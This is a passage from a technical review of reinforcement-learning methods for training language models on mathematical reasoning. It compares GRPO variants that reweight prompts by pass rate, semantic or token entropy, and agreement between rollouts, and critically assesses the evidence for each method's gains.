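The clearest gain came on arithmetic puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from about 2.5% to about 74% with GRPO, and to about 80% with Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R. Giving every prompt equal weight, which already counts hard prompts more than GRPO does, did no better than GRPO. This suggests that hard prompts have to count for more than easy ones. When Heckel and colleagues made Plateau-R ignore groups with no correct rollouts, it trained less stably and did worse, but still better than GRPO.

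On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Plateau-R slightly outperformed GRPO with a Llama model that started at 1.3% accuracy. So many groups of answers were entirely wrong that the researchers had to ignore those groups for the first 50 or 100 steps. The choice of weights made no visible difference in two further tests, where the models had already learned from worked examples how to reason and started at roughly 30 to 40%. Heckel and colleagues point out that many puzzle prompts still had low but non-zero pass rates late in training, whereas almost no MATH prompts did.

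They also model a prompt's pass rate p as growing at a speed proportional to p(1 − p)ω(p), where ω(p) is the prompt's weight. If the total of ω between the starting and target pass rates is fixed, GRPO's weighting reaches the target soonest. At low pass rates, however, the model needs about 1/p rollouts to find one correct answer. If each unit of time is weighted by 1/p to account for this, Sqrt-R is the best choice. The theory assumes that every reward is correct.

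Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, make a simpler change to DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards unanimous groups. Their method, DA3PO, doubles the advantages of correct rollouts when p is below 1/2. They trained two Qwen3 models with 16 rollouts per prompt. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 39.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 41.5% to 46.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Average pass@k rose by about six points for both models.

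The theoretical case for DA3PO is weaker than these results. Gan and colleagues calculate that, on hard prompts, discarding unanimous groups raises the expected penalty on wrong rollouts much more than the expected reward for correct ones. At p = 0.1 and G = 8, the penalty is multiplied by 1.92 and the reward by 1.00. But every rollout in the discarded groups had an advantage of zero, so discarding them only removes zeros from an average. In every group that DAPO keeps, the correct and wrong rollouts still have equal total weight.

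DA3PO also takes the opposite approach to Yu and colleagues, who improved pass@k by shrinking the advantages of correct rollouts. The experiments do not directly contradict each other, because DA3PO doubled advantages only on hard prompts, while Yu and colleagues changed them tenfold on all prompts.

### Learnable prompts and equal losses

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, strengthen GRPO's existing preference for medium prompts. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies each prompt's advantages by

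v = c(1 − 4(d − 1/2)²)

where d is the share of wrong rollouts and c is the model's confidence, calculated as the geometric mean of its token probabilities over the group. Since d = 1 − p, this simplifies to v = 4cp(1 − p). At equal confidence, a prompt with a pass rate of 1/2 then counts 3.5 times as much as one with a pass rate of 1/8.

CoDaPO also takes the four prompts with the highest v from each batch of 16 and samples four new groups of rollouts for each. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave CoDaPO and the baselines the same total number of steps, including these extra ones. Resampling gives the model more chances to answer a prompt correctly, but v is zero when no rollout in the first group is correct, so the hardest prompts rarely benefit.

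On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CoDaPO averaged 41.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 39.1% for GRPO. A curriculum that moved from the easiest MATH problems to the hardest reached 39.3%, and training on only the hardest level reached 38.0%. On three benchmarks, the weighting alone raised the average from 30.4% to 31.5%, and resampling raised it to 32.8%. CoDaPO also drops the KL penalty and averages over tokens, so some of its gain over GRPO may come from those changes instead of the prompt weights.

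The confidence term probably matters less as training goes on. In the same researchers' analysis of GRPO, average confidence started at 0.78 on the easiest MATH problems and 0.69 on the hardest. After 240 steps it was 0.86 on both, and it was high on wrong rollouts as well as correct ones.

*DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts by pass rate and learns a weight w for each level by minimising wL − ln w, where L is that level's loss. The minimum is at w = 1/L, which would make the weighted losses equal. DARO otherwise follows DAPO, including the removal of groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.4% for DAPO and 49.4% for GRPO.

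However, equal losses can still have unequal influence on the model. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so at the first step on a new batch the loss differs from zero only because correct and wrong rollouts differ in length. The weights therefore depend partly on length. The run may also have been too short for them to adjust. With the optimiser and learning rate that Zhou, Ma and colleagues used, a weight moves by roughly 0.001 per update, or at most about 0.6 over all 600 updates.

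### Protecting prompts the model has mastered

When all rollouts for a prompt are correct, GRPO provides no signal to keep the model solving it while training on other prompts. In the Qwen3 run that Liao and colleagues recorded, such prompts eventually made up about a quarter of each batch. One training step later, the model's average accuracy on them was about 95%.

Some of that drop probably comes from how the prompts were selected. A prompt that the model solves 95% of the time produces 16 correct rollouts out of 16 in 44% of groups, and fresh samples would average 95% even if the model had not changed. Sampling the same prompts twice from the same model would show how much of the drop is real forgetting.

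MCPO makes two changes. For prompts the model solves more than half the time, it divides the advantages by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, so the prompts' weight stays at its maximum instead of falling as the model improves. For mastered prompts, it adds a penalty only when an update changes a token's log-probability by more than 0.01 in either direction.

The penalty accounts for almost all the improvement in pass@1:

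| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% |
| New weights only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% |
| Penalty only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% |
| Both (MCPO) | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% |

The new weights raise the AIME 2024 score by 0.4 points, which is one extra correct answer out of 240 (eight samples on each of 30 problems). MCPO's results are therefore better evidence that preventing forgetting helps than that reweighting prompts does.

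### How the weights and the evidence compare

The next table gives each method's mean absolute advantage relative to its own value at p = 1/2. The CoDaPO values assume equal confidence. DARO is omitted because it learns its weights.

| Method | p = 1/8 | p = 1/2 | p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| GRPO | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Linear-R | 1.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sqrt-R | 1.32 | 1 | 0.50 |
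| DA3PO | 0.99 | 1 | 0.66 |
| CoDaPO | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| MCPO | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |

Linear-R weights a prompt at p = 1/8 seven times as heavily as one at p = 7/8. MCPO gives the harder prompt two thirds of the easier one's weight, and CoDaPO weights the two equally. All three methods outperform their baselines in their own papers, so either the best weights depend heavily on the model and data, or some of the gains come from something other than the weighting.

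| Method | Gain over the nearest baseline, in points | Repeated training runs | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric weighting | About 6 on puzzles, slight on GSM8K, none on two other sets | Three for Linear-R on puzzles | Several learning rates in some experiments |
| A-GRAE | 1.8 on MATH, 1.0 on AIME 2025 | Unclear | Shared settings |
| DA3PO | 5.1 and 5.4 | None reported | Shared settings, with the doubling factor compared on the test benchmarks |
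| CoDaPO | 1.6 to 2.2 | None reported | Shared settings |
| DARO | 0.5 to 2.4 | None reported | Shared settings |
| MCPO | 1.6 to 4.6 | None reported | Shared settings apart from DAPO's filter |

Two methods run with the same settings may not be equally well tuned. Changing the prompt weights changes the size and noise of the updates, so a learning rate that suits one method may not suit another. Gan and colleagues also tried three amplification factors and reported the best, while DAPO had no comparable setting to adjust. But all three factors beat DAPO, by 1.8 to 5.1 points on the smaller model.

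Repeated training runs would show how much of each gain is due to chance. Heckel and colleagues' three runs of Linear-R on the puzzles ended close together. They ran each baseline only once, but three different baselines finished near 74% and three versions that favoured hard prompts finished near 80%, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. A-GRAE's error margins come from 16 runs on AIME and AMC and four on MATH. Since the number of runs varies by benchmark, these look like repeated evaluations of one trained model, which would not measure variation between training runs.

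The smaller gains are hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Zhou, Lu and colleagues report averages of 31.98% and 31.53% for what appears to be the same CoDaPO weighting. In the DARO experiments, DAPO's average on the 7-billion-parameter model fell by 0.9 points between steps 200 and 300. At step 300, DARO led DAPO by 1.7 points on that model, 1.1 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.1 on Llama.

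DA3PO's gain of about five points is too large to dismiss in this way, but its baseline was weak. Gan and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on the same 17,000 questions, but Gan's model scored 24.6% on AIME 2024 while Liao's scored 40.0%. Gan's team limited responses to about 4,000 tokens and Liao's to about 20,000, which may explain much of the difference. DA3PO scored 30.5%, well below plain DAPO in Liao's setup, so its advantage might shrink there.

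### When a rare correct answer is luck or a labelling error

The argument for favouring hard prompts is that reinforcing a rare sound solution teaches the model something it could not yet do reliably. The weight on that solution depends on the method. If the model succeeds once in eight attempts, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.88 in Dr. GRPO, 2.65 in GRPO, 5.29 in DA3PO and 7 in Linear-R.

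The checker looks only at the final answer, so training reinforces a lucky correct answer as strongly as a well-reasoned one. Suppose the model solves a problem by sound reasoning in 1% of rollouts and reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 2%. Two thirds of the rollouts that training reinforces would then contain faulty reasoning. This share should fall as the model improves and sound solutions become more common, so the danger is greatest for rarely solved prompts, which these methods favour most.

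Prompts with wrong gold answers also end up among the hard ones, because a model that solves them correctly gets no reward. If 2% of gold answers are wrong and the model rarely matches them, and 10% of correctly labelled prompts are hard, about 17% of the prompts that look hard are mislabelled. The rare rollout marked correct on a mislabelled prompt has reproduced the error. If all eight rollouts give the true answer, GRPO makes no update, but Linear-R lowers the probability of all eight. SEED-GRPO weights prompts in the opposite direction, making smaller updates where the model's answers disagree, so it would reduce the influence of a single lucky guess.

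Heckel and colleagues' puzzles largely avoid both problems. A program can check whether an equation uses the permitted numbers and reaches the target, so no gold answer is needed that could be wrong, and an equation that passes is itself a solution. The large gain on these puzzles shows that hard prompts can be valuable when the reward is reliable, but it is little evidence about training on problems collected from the web, where some gold answers are wrong.

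Benchmark accuracy alone does not distinguish between the three explanations. People or a proof checker could grade the reasoning in rare correct rollouts. Researchers could also test the trained model on the same problems with different numbers, where it should still succeed if it learned a method rather than guessed a lucky number. To find labelling errors, they could look for problems where most rollouts agree on an answer other than the gold one, such as seven of eight. Either the model has a misconception or the label is wrong, and a person can check which.

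The most direct test would be to corrupt a known share of the gold answers, then train with GRPO and with a method that favours hard prompts, using equal tuning and several seeds for each. If the method's advantage over GRPO disappears when a few percent of the answers are wrong, the advantage depends on cleaner labels than many training sets have.

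## Scaling updates by semantic entropy and by token entropy

SEED-GRPO uses semantic entropy to make smaller updates on prompts where the model's answers disagree. If the model gets two of eight attempts right on each of two prompts, pass-rate weighting gives both prompts the same weight. But semantic entropy is higher for a prompt with six different wrong answers than for one where all six are the same. Other methods use token entropy to determine which parts of an answer should change most. The methods in this section still need gold answers or another outside check to set the reward.

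### How SEED-GRPO changes an update

Chen and colleagues start from Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. An update works as follows.

1. The trainer scores G rollouts, eight by default, against the gold answer and computes each advantage Aᵢ as in Dr. GRPO.
2. The trainer computes the semantic entropy SE of the final answers and divides it by its maximum, log G.
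3. The trainer multiplies every advantage in the group by the same factor:

Âᵢ = Aᵢ × f(α·SE/log G)

Here f is a decreasing function and α sets how strongly uncertainty affects the advantage. The default is a linear f with α = 0.02. Chen and colleagues do not give the formula for f, but they say that confident prompts keep their original advantages, which suggests f(x) = 1 − x. When a reader on Hugging Face asked for the exact form, Chen and colleagues replied only that f must shrink the advantage as entropy rises.

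If f(x) = 1 − x, no advantage shrinks by more than 2%. A reimplementation by d'Aliberti (2025), *Source code for maxent_grpo.config.grpo*, lists the official base value of α as 0.0417 and divides it by log G, which yields 0.02 for eight rollouts. The published 0.02 may therefore already include that division, in which case the released code can shrink an advantage by up to 4.2%.

The reimplementation also suggests how the entropy stays between 0 and log G, which it would not do if it were computed from raw sequence probabilities. The reimplementation uses the average log-probability per token, and maxent-grpo's *maxent_grpo.training.rewards* describes an entropy over normalised cluster probabilities.

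The table applies the paper's entropy formula, with cluster shares as the probabilities, to four groups of eight.

| Group | SE/log G | Factor if the largest cut is 2% | Factor if the largest cut is 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct, 1 wrong | 0.53 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| 2 correct, 6 with the same wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| 2 correct, 6 with different wrong answers | 0.95 | 0.981 | 0.960 |
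| 1 correct, 7 with different wrong answers | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.958 |

A group with zero entropy would keep its full weight, but it doesn't change the model because its answers are all right or all wrong, which makes its advantages zero. Every group that does change the model contains at least two clusters, so with this formula its SE/log G is at least 1/3, and the factors for these groups differ by less than 3%. With the entropy of cluster shares, they differ by less than 4%. By comparison, Dr. GRPO already gives a prompt with a pass rate of 1/2 about 2.3 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 1/8.

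### Why shrink the uncertain prompts

Chen and colleagues argue that widely scattered answers usually mean a problem is beyond the model's current ability, so a large update could fit the model to a noisy reward. They take consistent answers to indicate an understanding that is safer to build on. They compare the method to a curriculum in which the model takes larger steps on problems it can handle and smaller ones on the rest.

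The opposing argument is that a rare correct answer to a hard problem is the most valuable in the batch. Heckel and colleagues' results on arithmetic puzzles support this. Chen and colleagues began with the same intuition. In the Hugging Face discussion, they say they first tried amplifying the advantages on high-entropy prompts, but training became severely unstable and the model quickly collapsed. They suspect this strategy favors "high-risk, high-reward outliers" over steadier signals.

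They do not say how large the amplification was. A change of 2 to 4% in the other direction would be unlikely to ruin a training run, so they probably used a much larger one. Heckel and colleagues trained successfully with their strongest weighting, a factor of seven, but on puzzles whose rewards are more reliable than those for MATH problems.

Semantic entropy is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer has low semantic entropy, and another reader worried that SEED-GRPO would reinforce the error. Chen and colleagues replied that wrong answers to truly hard problems usually vary widely, and said they might try putting identical wrong answers in separate clusters.

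SEED-GRPO uses gold answers to determine the sign of each advantage, so it does not reinforce an error just because the model repeats it. If every rollout in a group gives the same wrong answer, there is no update. If one rollout in eight is correct and the other seven repeat an error, the update favours the correct one, and the low entropy keeps that update nearly full size. Splitting the identical wrong answers into separate clusters would raise the entropy and weaken the update. EMPO can reinforce repeated errors, because it rewards agreement without checking the answers.

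### What SEED-GRPO gained

Chen and colleagues trained on about 8,500 MATH problems of medium to high difficulty and tested on the five usual benchmarks.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 51.4 | 43.3 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| SEED-GRPO, three runs | 54.7 ± 2.0 | 43.3 ± 3.4 | 64.7 ± 4.9 | 82.2 ± 1.4 | 35.0 ± 1.6 | 45.2 ± 2.2 |
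| SEED-GRPO, best result | 56.6 | 46.7 | 69.9 | 83.0 | 36.7 | 46.8 |
| SEED-GRPO, 16 rollouts | 58.2 | 56.7 | 68.7 | 83.4 | 34.2 | 48.0 |

SEED-GRPO's headline gain of 5.2 points compares its best result with a single figure for Dr. GRPO. Its reported average over three runs is 3.3 points above the baseline, but the five benchmark means in that row average 54.1, which would make the gain 2.7 points. If Dr. GRPO varies as much between runs as SEED-GRPO does, a gap of this size is 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors. Over the three runs, SEED-GRPO shows no gain on AIME and gains of four to five points on Minerva and OlympiadBench.

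Doubling the number of rollouts to 16 raised the average by another 1.6 points. The AIME score rose by ten points, or three problems, which alone added 2.0 points to the average. The other four benchmarks fell slightly on balance. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to a more accurate estimate of semantic entropy, but 16 rollouts also improve the estimate of the mean reward and make unanimous groups rarer. They did not run Dr. GRPO with 16 rollouts, which would have helped separate these effects.

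The results on other models add little evidence. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 42.1 to 43.5. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason reached 64.0 with SEED-GRPO, but there is no Dr. GRPO run on that model to compare it with. Four of the six figures for the same model before SEED-GRPO training, including the average, exactly match those for the Dr. GRPO model, so they appear to have been copied by mistake.

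### Whether a change of a few percent can explain the gain

The runs also differed in length. Assuming one batch of 128 prompts per step, they used these numbers of rollouts:

| 7B run | Steps | Rollouts per prompt | Total rollouts | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 400 | 8 | 410,000 | 43.3 | 80.0 |
| SEED-GRPO | 384 | 8 | 393,000 | 40.0 | 81.4 |
| SEED-GRPO | 928 | 8 | 950,000 | 46.7 | 83.0 |
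| SEED-GRPO | 360 | 16 | 737,000 | 56.7 | 83.4 |

After nearly the same number of training steps, SEED-GRPO solved one fewer AIME problem than Dr. GRPO and seven more of the 500 MATH problems. The run that averaged 56.6 took more than twice as many steps as the baseline. Chen and colleagues say that SEED-GRPO stayed ahead of the baselines throughout training, but they don't report a final Dr. GRPO score at 928 steps.

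The results for different values of α are hard to explain as an effect of the entropy weights. With α at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the average score was 52.7, 56.6 and 54.6. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.02 changes each advantage by at most about 2%, yet the average rose by 3.9 points and the AMC score by 9.7. Chen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. With that much variation, the best and worst of three runs of the same method would typically differ by 3.4 points, so variation between runs could explain the whole pattern.

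The comparison between two choices of f supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that a linear f did better than an exponential one. If the exponential version is e^(−x) with the same α, its smallest factor is 0.9802, compared with 0.98 for the linear version, so the two should give the same result apart from chance.

A small change can still grow over hundreds of steps, since each update affects the next batch of rollouts, but random changes can grow in the same way. A useful control would multiply the advantages by random factors between 0.96 and 1, with the same number of steps and several seeds. If this control performed as well as SEED-GRPO, the improvement would not be due to semantic entropy.

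Independent results are scarce. maxent-grpo's *Method Identity* lists matching 1.5-billion-parameter configurations for SEED-GRPO and Dr. GRPO but no scores, which would allow a fair comparison. The published results are weak evidence for the idea. A larger α would test it properly, and the method may work better with one.

### Entropy collapse and entropy explosion

The instability that Chen and colleagues saw relates to the broader problem of how random the model's choices remain during training. In entropy collapse, token entropy falls rapidly towards zero and the rollouts become nearly identical. The rollouts in a group then tend to give the same answer, which gives GRPO little training signal. In entropy explosion, token entropy rises until the output becomes erratic.

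Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, use a formula from earlier work to explain the direction of the change. For a small update with learning rate η, the entropy of one next-token distribution changes by about

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a), π(a)A(a))

where π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from π. Entropy falls when the tokens the model already favours are also the ones with high advantages.

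Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the common one leads to the right answer. The mean reward is 0.9, so the advantages are +0.1 for the common token and −0.9 for the rare one. The covariance is 0.036, and entropy falls by 0.036η. If the rare token is the right one, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.9, and entropy rises by the same amount. A competent model is usually right when it is confident, so training tends to lower entropy. Updates that strongly amplify rare successes tend to raise entropy, which might destabilise training.

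Some methods control entropy by treating correct and wrong rollouts differently. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attributes both entropy collapse and entropy explosion to GRPO's use of the mean reward as its baseline, and replaces the mean with a quantile of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the quantile is 40%, the baseline is 0 when the pass rate is at most 60% and 1 when it is higher. So if two of eight rollouts are correct, only those two affect the update, and if seven are correct, only the wrong one does.

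*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) shrinks positive advantages in low-entropy groups, to avoid overusing answers the model already prefers. In high-entropy groups it shrinks negative advantages, to preserve alternatives, and leaves the positive advantages of rare successes intact. SEED-GRPO shrinks both kinds in uncertain groups, so it learns less from those successes. The 2026 method outperformed GRPO with two base models on thirteen benchmarks that included physics, programming and instruction following. This range makes for a better test than mathematics alone, where one level of entropy may suit most prompts.

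### Ordering prompts from low to high semantic entropy

Cao and colleagues' own method, SENT, delays uncertain prompts instead of giving them less weight. Before training, the model answers each prompt eight times. SENT sorts the prompts by the semantic entropy of those answers, then trains on the low-entropy half first and the high-entropy half second. Most prompts in their 17,000-question dataset have an entropy between 1.0 and 1.75, out of a maximum of 2.08.

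The ordering is based only on the starting model, so it may be out of date by the second stage. It also ranks prompts as easy when the model repeats the same wrong answer, although GRPO gets no training signal from them while all the answers agree.

SENT also applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, which make up about 80% of the text, to keep them near the reference model. The penalty's strength is 0.5, but it rises to 2 for those tokens whose probability and advantage rise together most strongly and which therefore contribute most to entropy collapse. High-entropy tokens have no penalty.

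The gains over GRPO were large. Averaging the accuracy on six benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem, gives these results:

| Starting model | GRPO | SENT |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.5 | 66.5 |

On the 7-billion-parameter model, almost all of the gain came from the two AIME sets and AMC. MATH500 fell by 0.9 points, and OlympiadBench and Minerva rose by less than half a point each. On the 14-billion-parameter model, SENT's two MATH500 scores match its AMC scores (100 and 93.75), which may be another copying error.

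The comparison on the smallest model overstates SENT's benefit, because GRPO brought that model's average below the 37.9 it scored before training. The trainer limited responses to 2,048 tokens and gave no reward for unfinished answers. This model often writes much longer responses, so GRPO may have taught it to cut its reasoning short. On OlympiadBench, its answers averaged about 1,000 tokens after GRPO and 4,000 after SENT. SENT's penalty on changing confident tokens may have helped mainly by preserving the model's original way of reasoning.

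Tests of the separate parts show how much the ordering contributed:

| 1.5B model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.4 |
| GRPO with the two-stage ordering | 42.1 |
| GRPO with the token penalties | 43.3 |
| Both, with two stages | 43.8 |
| Both, with three stages | 42.3 |

The ordering alone recovered most of what GRPO had lost and added about four points to the untrained model. But with the token penalties in place, the ordering added only 0.5 points, and splitting the data into three stages was worse than not ordering it. Cao and colleagues do not compare ordering by semantic entropy with ordering by pass rate. That comparison would require nothing extra, since the dataset includes gold answers, and it would show whether semantic entropy is the better guide to difficulty.

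### Dividing credit within an answer

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, even though some tokens determine how the model approaches a problem and others only complete a phrase. Several methods use uncertainty to give some tokens more credit than others, but they differ in which tokens they favor.

GTPO gives uncertain tokens in correct rollouts a larger share of the reward, on the reasoning that these are the points where the rollout could have taken a different path. The training library retrain implements a version with a setting β, where β = 0 gives every token equal weight. According to its documentation, the calculation needs the whole next-token distribution, over a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, because the probability of the sampled token alone is a poor substitute. A related option, HICRA, adds α|A| to the advantage A of planning tokens, which increases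 their reward in a correct answer and reduces their penalty in a wrong one.

UCAS (uncertainty-aware advantage shaping) first adjusts a whole rollout's advantage according to the model's overall confidence, then penalises tokens whose raw scores show high certainty. This is meant to encourage correct answers reached through uncertain steps and discourage confident mistakes. UCAS outperformed standard training on five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

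By contrast, entropy-modulated policy gradients (EMPG), a method for agents that act many times before receiving a reward, reduces updates from uncertain steps because they are already larger than those from confident steps. For a distribution π over tokens, the average squared length of the gradient of log π with respect to the model's raw scores is 1 − Σπ². This is 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.5 for an even split between two tokens.

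If A is the rollout's advantage and Hₜ the normalised entropy at step t, EMPG uses

Aₜ = A·g(Hₜ) + ζ·f(Hₜ₊₁)

The factor g is e^(−kHₜ) divided by its average over the batch, so it redistributes credit without changing the average weight. The second term, scaled by ζ, is a bonus for actions that lead to a step where the model is more certain.

In a batch of three steps from one rollout, with entropies of 0, 0.5 and 1 and k = 1, the values of g are 1.52, 0.92 and 0.56. If the rollout is correct and has an advantage of +0.75, the steps receive +1.14, +0.69 and +0.42 before the bonus. If it is wrong and has an advantage of −0.25, they receive −0.38, −0.23 and −0.14. The scaling therefore gives confident steps the most credit when a rollout succeeds and the largest penalty when it fails. EMPG outperformed GRPO and DAPO on simulated online shopping, household tasks described in text, and multi-step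 web search.

Differences between these tasks and mathematics may explain the disagreement. A model solving a mathematics problem can benefit from trying an unlikely approach, and it can correct a false start later in the same answer. An agent that takes an uncertain action may be unable to undo it, and a large update on that action may reinforce a lucky guess. The methods also start from different models with different entropies, so raising entropy could help one run and harm another.

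Cao and colleagues compared several ways of controlling entropy on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The figures are average accuracies over the six benchmarks with 8, 16 and 32 samples.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 34.9 |
| GRPO with a capped advantage bonus for uncertain tokens | 38.2 |
| GRPO with a reward for high entropy | 39.9 |
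| GRPO with a KL penalty on high-covariance tokens | 40.6 |
| GRPO with entropy added to the objective | 40.8 |
| GRPO with clipping of high-covariance tokens | 41.9 |
| GRPO with low-entropy tokens left out of the update | 43.0 |
| SENT | 44.0 |

Directly encouraging uncertainty helped less than limiting changes to confident tokens. One reason may be that token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. Cao and colleagues found common words such as "the" and "of" among both low-entropy and high-entropy tokens, so a bonus for uncertainty partly rewards different phrasing. The ranking is less reliable than it looks, because they chose the combination of SENT's thresholds that scored best on the test benchmarks, while the other methods ran with shared settings.

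More recent methods aim to keep exploration without letting entropy grow indefinitely. *UP* (2026) keeps the clipping limit on negative advantages but removes it on positive ones, so that a correct but unlikely answer can gain probability faster. *STARE* (2026) adjusts token advantages to hold entropy within a target band, raising it when it is too low and reducing it when it is too high. Training remained stable for thousands of steps on models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 4 to 8% above DAPO and other baselines.

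## Rewarding agreement in place of correct answers

The methods described so far use uncertainty to adjust rewards that come from gold answers. EMPO, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2025, rewards agreement between rollouts instead. On mathematics, it did about as well as GRPO with gold answers, but part of its gain came from teaching the model to state answers in a form the grader could read.

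### How EMPO works

EMPO keeps most of GRPO but drops the comparison with a gold answer. An update on one question works as follows.

1. The current policy produces a group of G rollouts. Zhang and colleagues used 7 in mathematics and 12 on free-text questions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and sorts them into semantic clusters, ignoring the reasoning.
3. The trainer computes the semantic entropy of the cluster shares and skips the question if the entropy is above an upper threshold or below a lower one.
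4. Each rollout receives its cluster's share as its reward, rᵢ = n_k/G, where n_k is the number of rollouts in the cluster.
5. The trainer computes advantages from these rewards and updates the policy as in GRPO, without a KL penalty.

The upper threshold removes questions where the answers vary so widely that even the largest cluster is unreliable. The lower threshold removes questions where most of the model's answers already agree and further training could make it overconfident. For example, in a group that splits 7–1, the rollout with the minority answer has an advantage of −2.65, so training would suppress it even if it were the only correct one.

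Suppose eight answers split into clusters of 4, 3 and 1. The rewards are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, with a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.121 across the eight answers. The table compares EMPO's advantages with those from two other rewards. One is a majority-vote reward, which is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for the rest, and the other is based on a gold answer that matches the cluster of three.

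| Cluster size | EMPO reward | EMPO advantage | Majority-vote advantage | Gold-answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.77 | +1.00 | −0.77 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.375 | −0.26 | −1.00 | +1.29 |
| 1 | 0.125 | −2.32 | −1.00 | −0.77 |

EMPO makes the correct answer less likely and the most common wrong answer more likely. The thresholds are unlikely to prevent this, because the group's entropy is moderate, at 0.97 out of a possible 2.08. A majority-vote reward has the same effect but penalises each correct rollout almost four times as much. EMPO puts most of its penalty on the lone answer, which does little harm if that answer is a slip but a lot if it is the only correct one.

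Under EMPO, when a group of seven or eight rollouts has a single most common answer, only that answer can have a positive advantage. In larger groups, the second most common answer can have one too. For example, if twelve rollouts split into a cluster of four, a cluster of three and five single answers, the cluster of three has a reward of 0.25 and the mean reward is 0.21, so training reinforces both large clusters.

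### The quantity that EMPO lowers

Let p_k be the share of cluster k. A rollout picked at random from the group belongs to cluster k with probability p_k, and its reward is then p_k. The expected reward is therefore

Σₖ p_k × p_k = Σₖ p_k²

This is the probability that two answers drawn independently from the same distribution agree. It equals 1 when every answer is the same and 1/K when K answers are equally likely. *Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression for whole responses and uses it to explain why majority voting concentrates probability on the most likely answer.

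The negative logarithm of this sum, −log Σ p_k², is the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is similar to Shannon entropy but gives more weight to common outcomes. Raising the expected reward lowers this entropy. Lowering Shannon entropy directly would require a reward of log p_k, whose expected value is Σ p_k log p_k, or −H. In the 4–3–1 example, that reward would give advantages of +0.64, −0.01 and −2.52, so the probability of the three-answer cluster would barely change.

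The two entropies usually fall together, but not always. Groups of eight answers that split 4–1–1–1–1 and 2–2–2–2 have the same Shannon entropy, 1.39, but their expected rewards are 0.31 and 0.25. EMPO can therefore increase its reward by making one answer dominant without reducing semantic entropy.

### Results in mathematics and on free-text questions

For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 questions from the public NuminaMath collection. Their baselines included supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and Qwen's instruct model, which Alibaba trained further on private data.

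| 7B model | Average | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30.7 | 64.8 | 15.1 | 26.7 | 6.7 | 40.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0 | 72.2 | 34.6 | 33.2 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| GRPO with gold answers | 46.8 | 77.8 | 39.7 | 39.1 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| EMPO | 48.1 | 78.0 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 20.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen's instruct model | 49.4 | 82.8 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 16.7 | 62.5 |

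EMPO's lead over GRPO comes entirely from AMC, where it solved three more of the 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, GRPO averages 44.2 and EMPO 43.9. The 1.5-billion-parameter models also scored about the same, at 42.0 and 42.1. These scores are based on one answer per problem, so they show that EMPO roughly matched GRPO but not that it did better.

For free text, Zhang and colleagues trained on 18,000 questions from several subjects and tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields. They also prompted the base models with five worked examples, which requires no training.

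| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8 | 32.1 | 32.7 |
| Base with five worked examples | 35.3 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| EMPO | 34.1 | 50.1 | 58.8 |
| GRPO with gold answers | 35.2 | 54.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen's instruct model | 44.5 | 55.2 | 62.9 |

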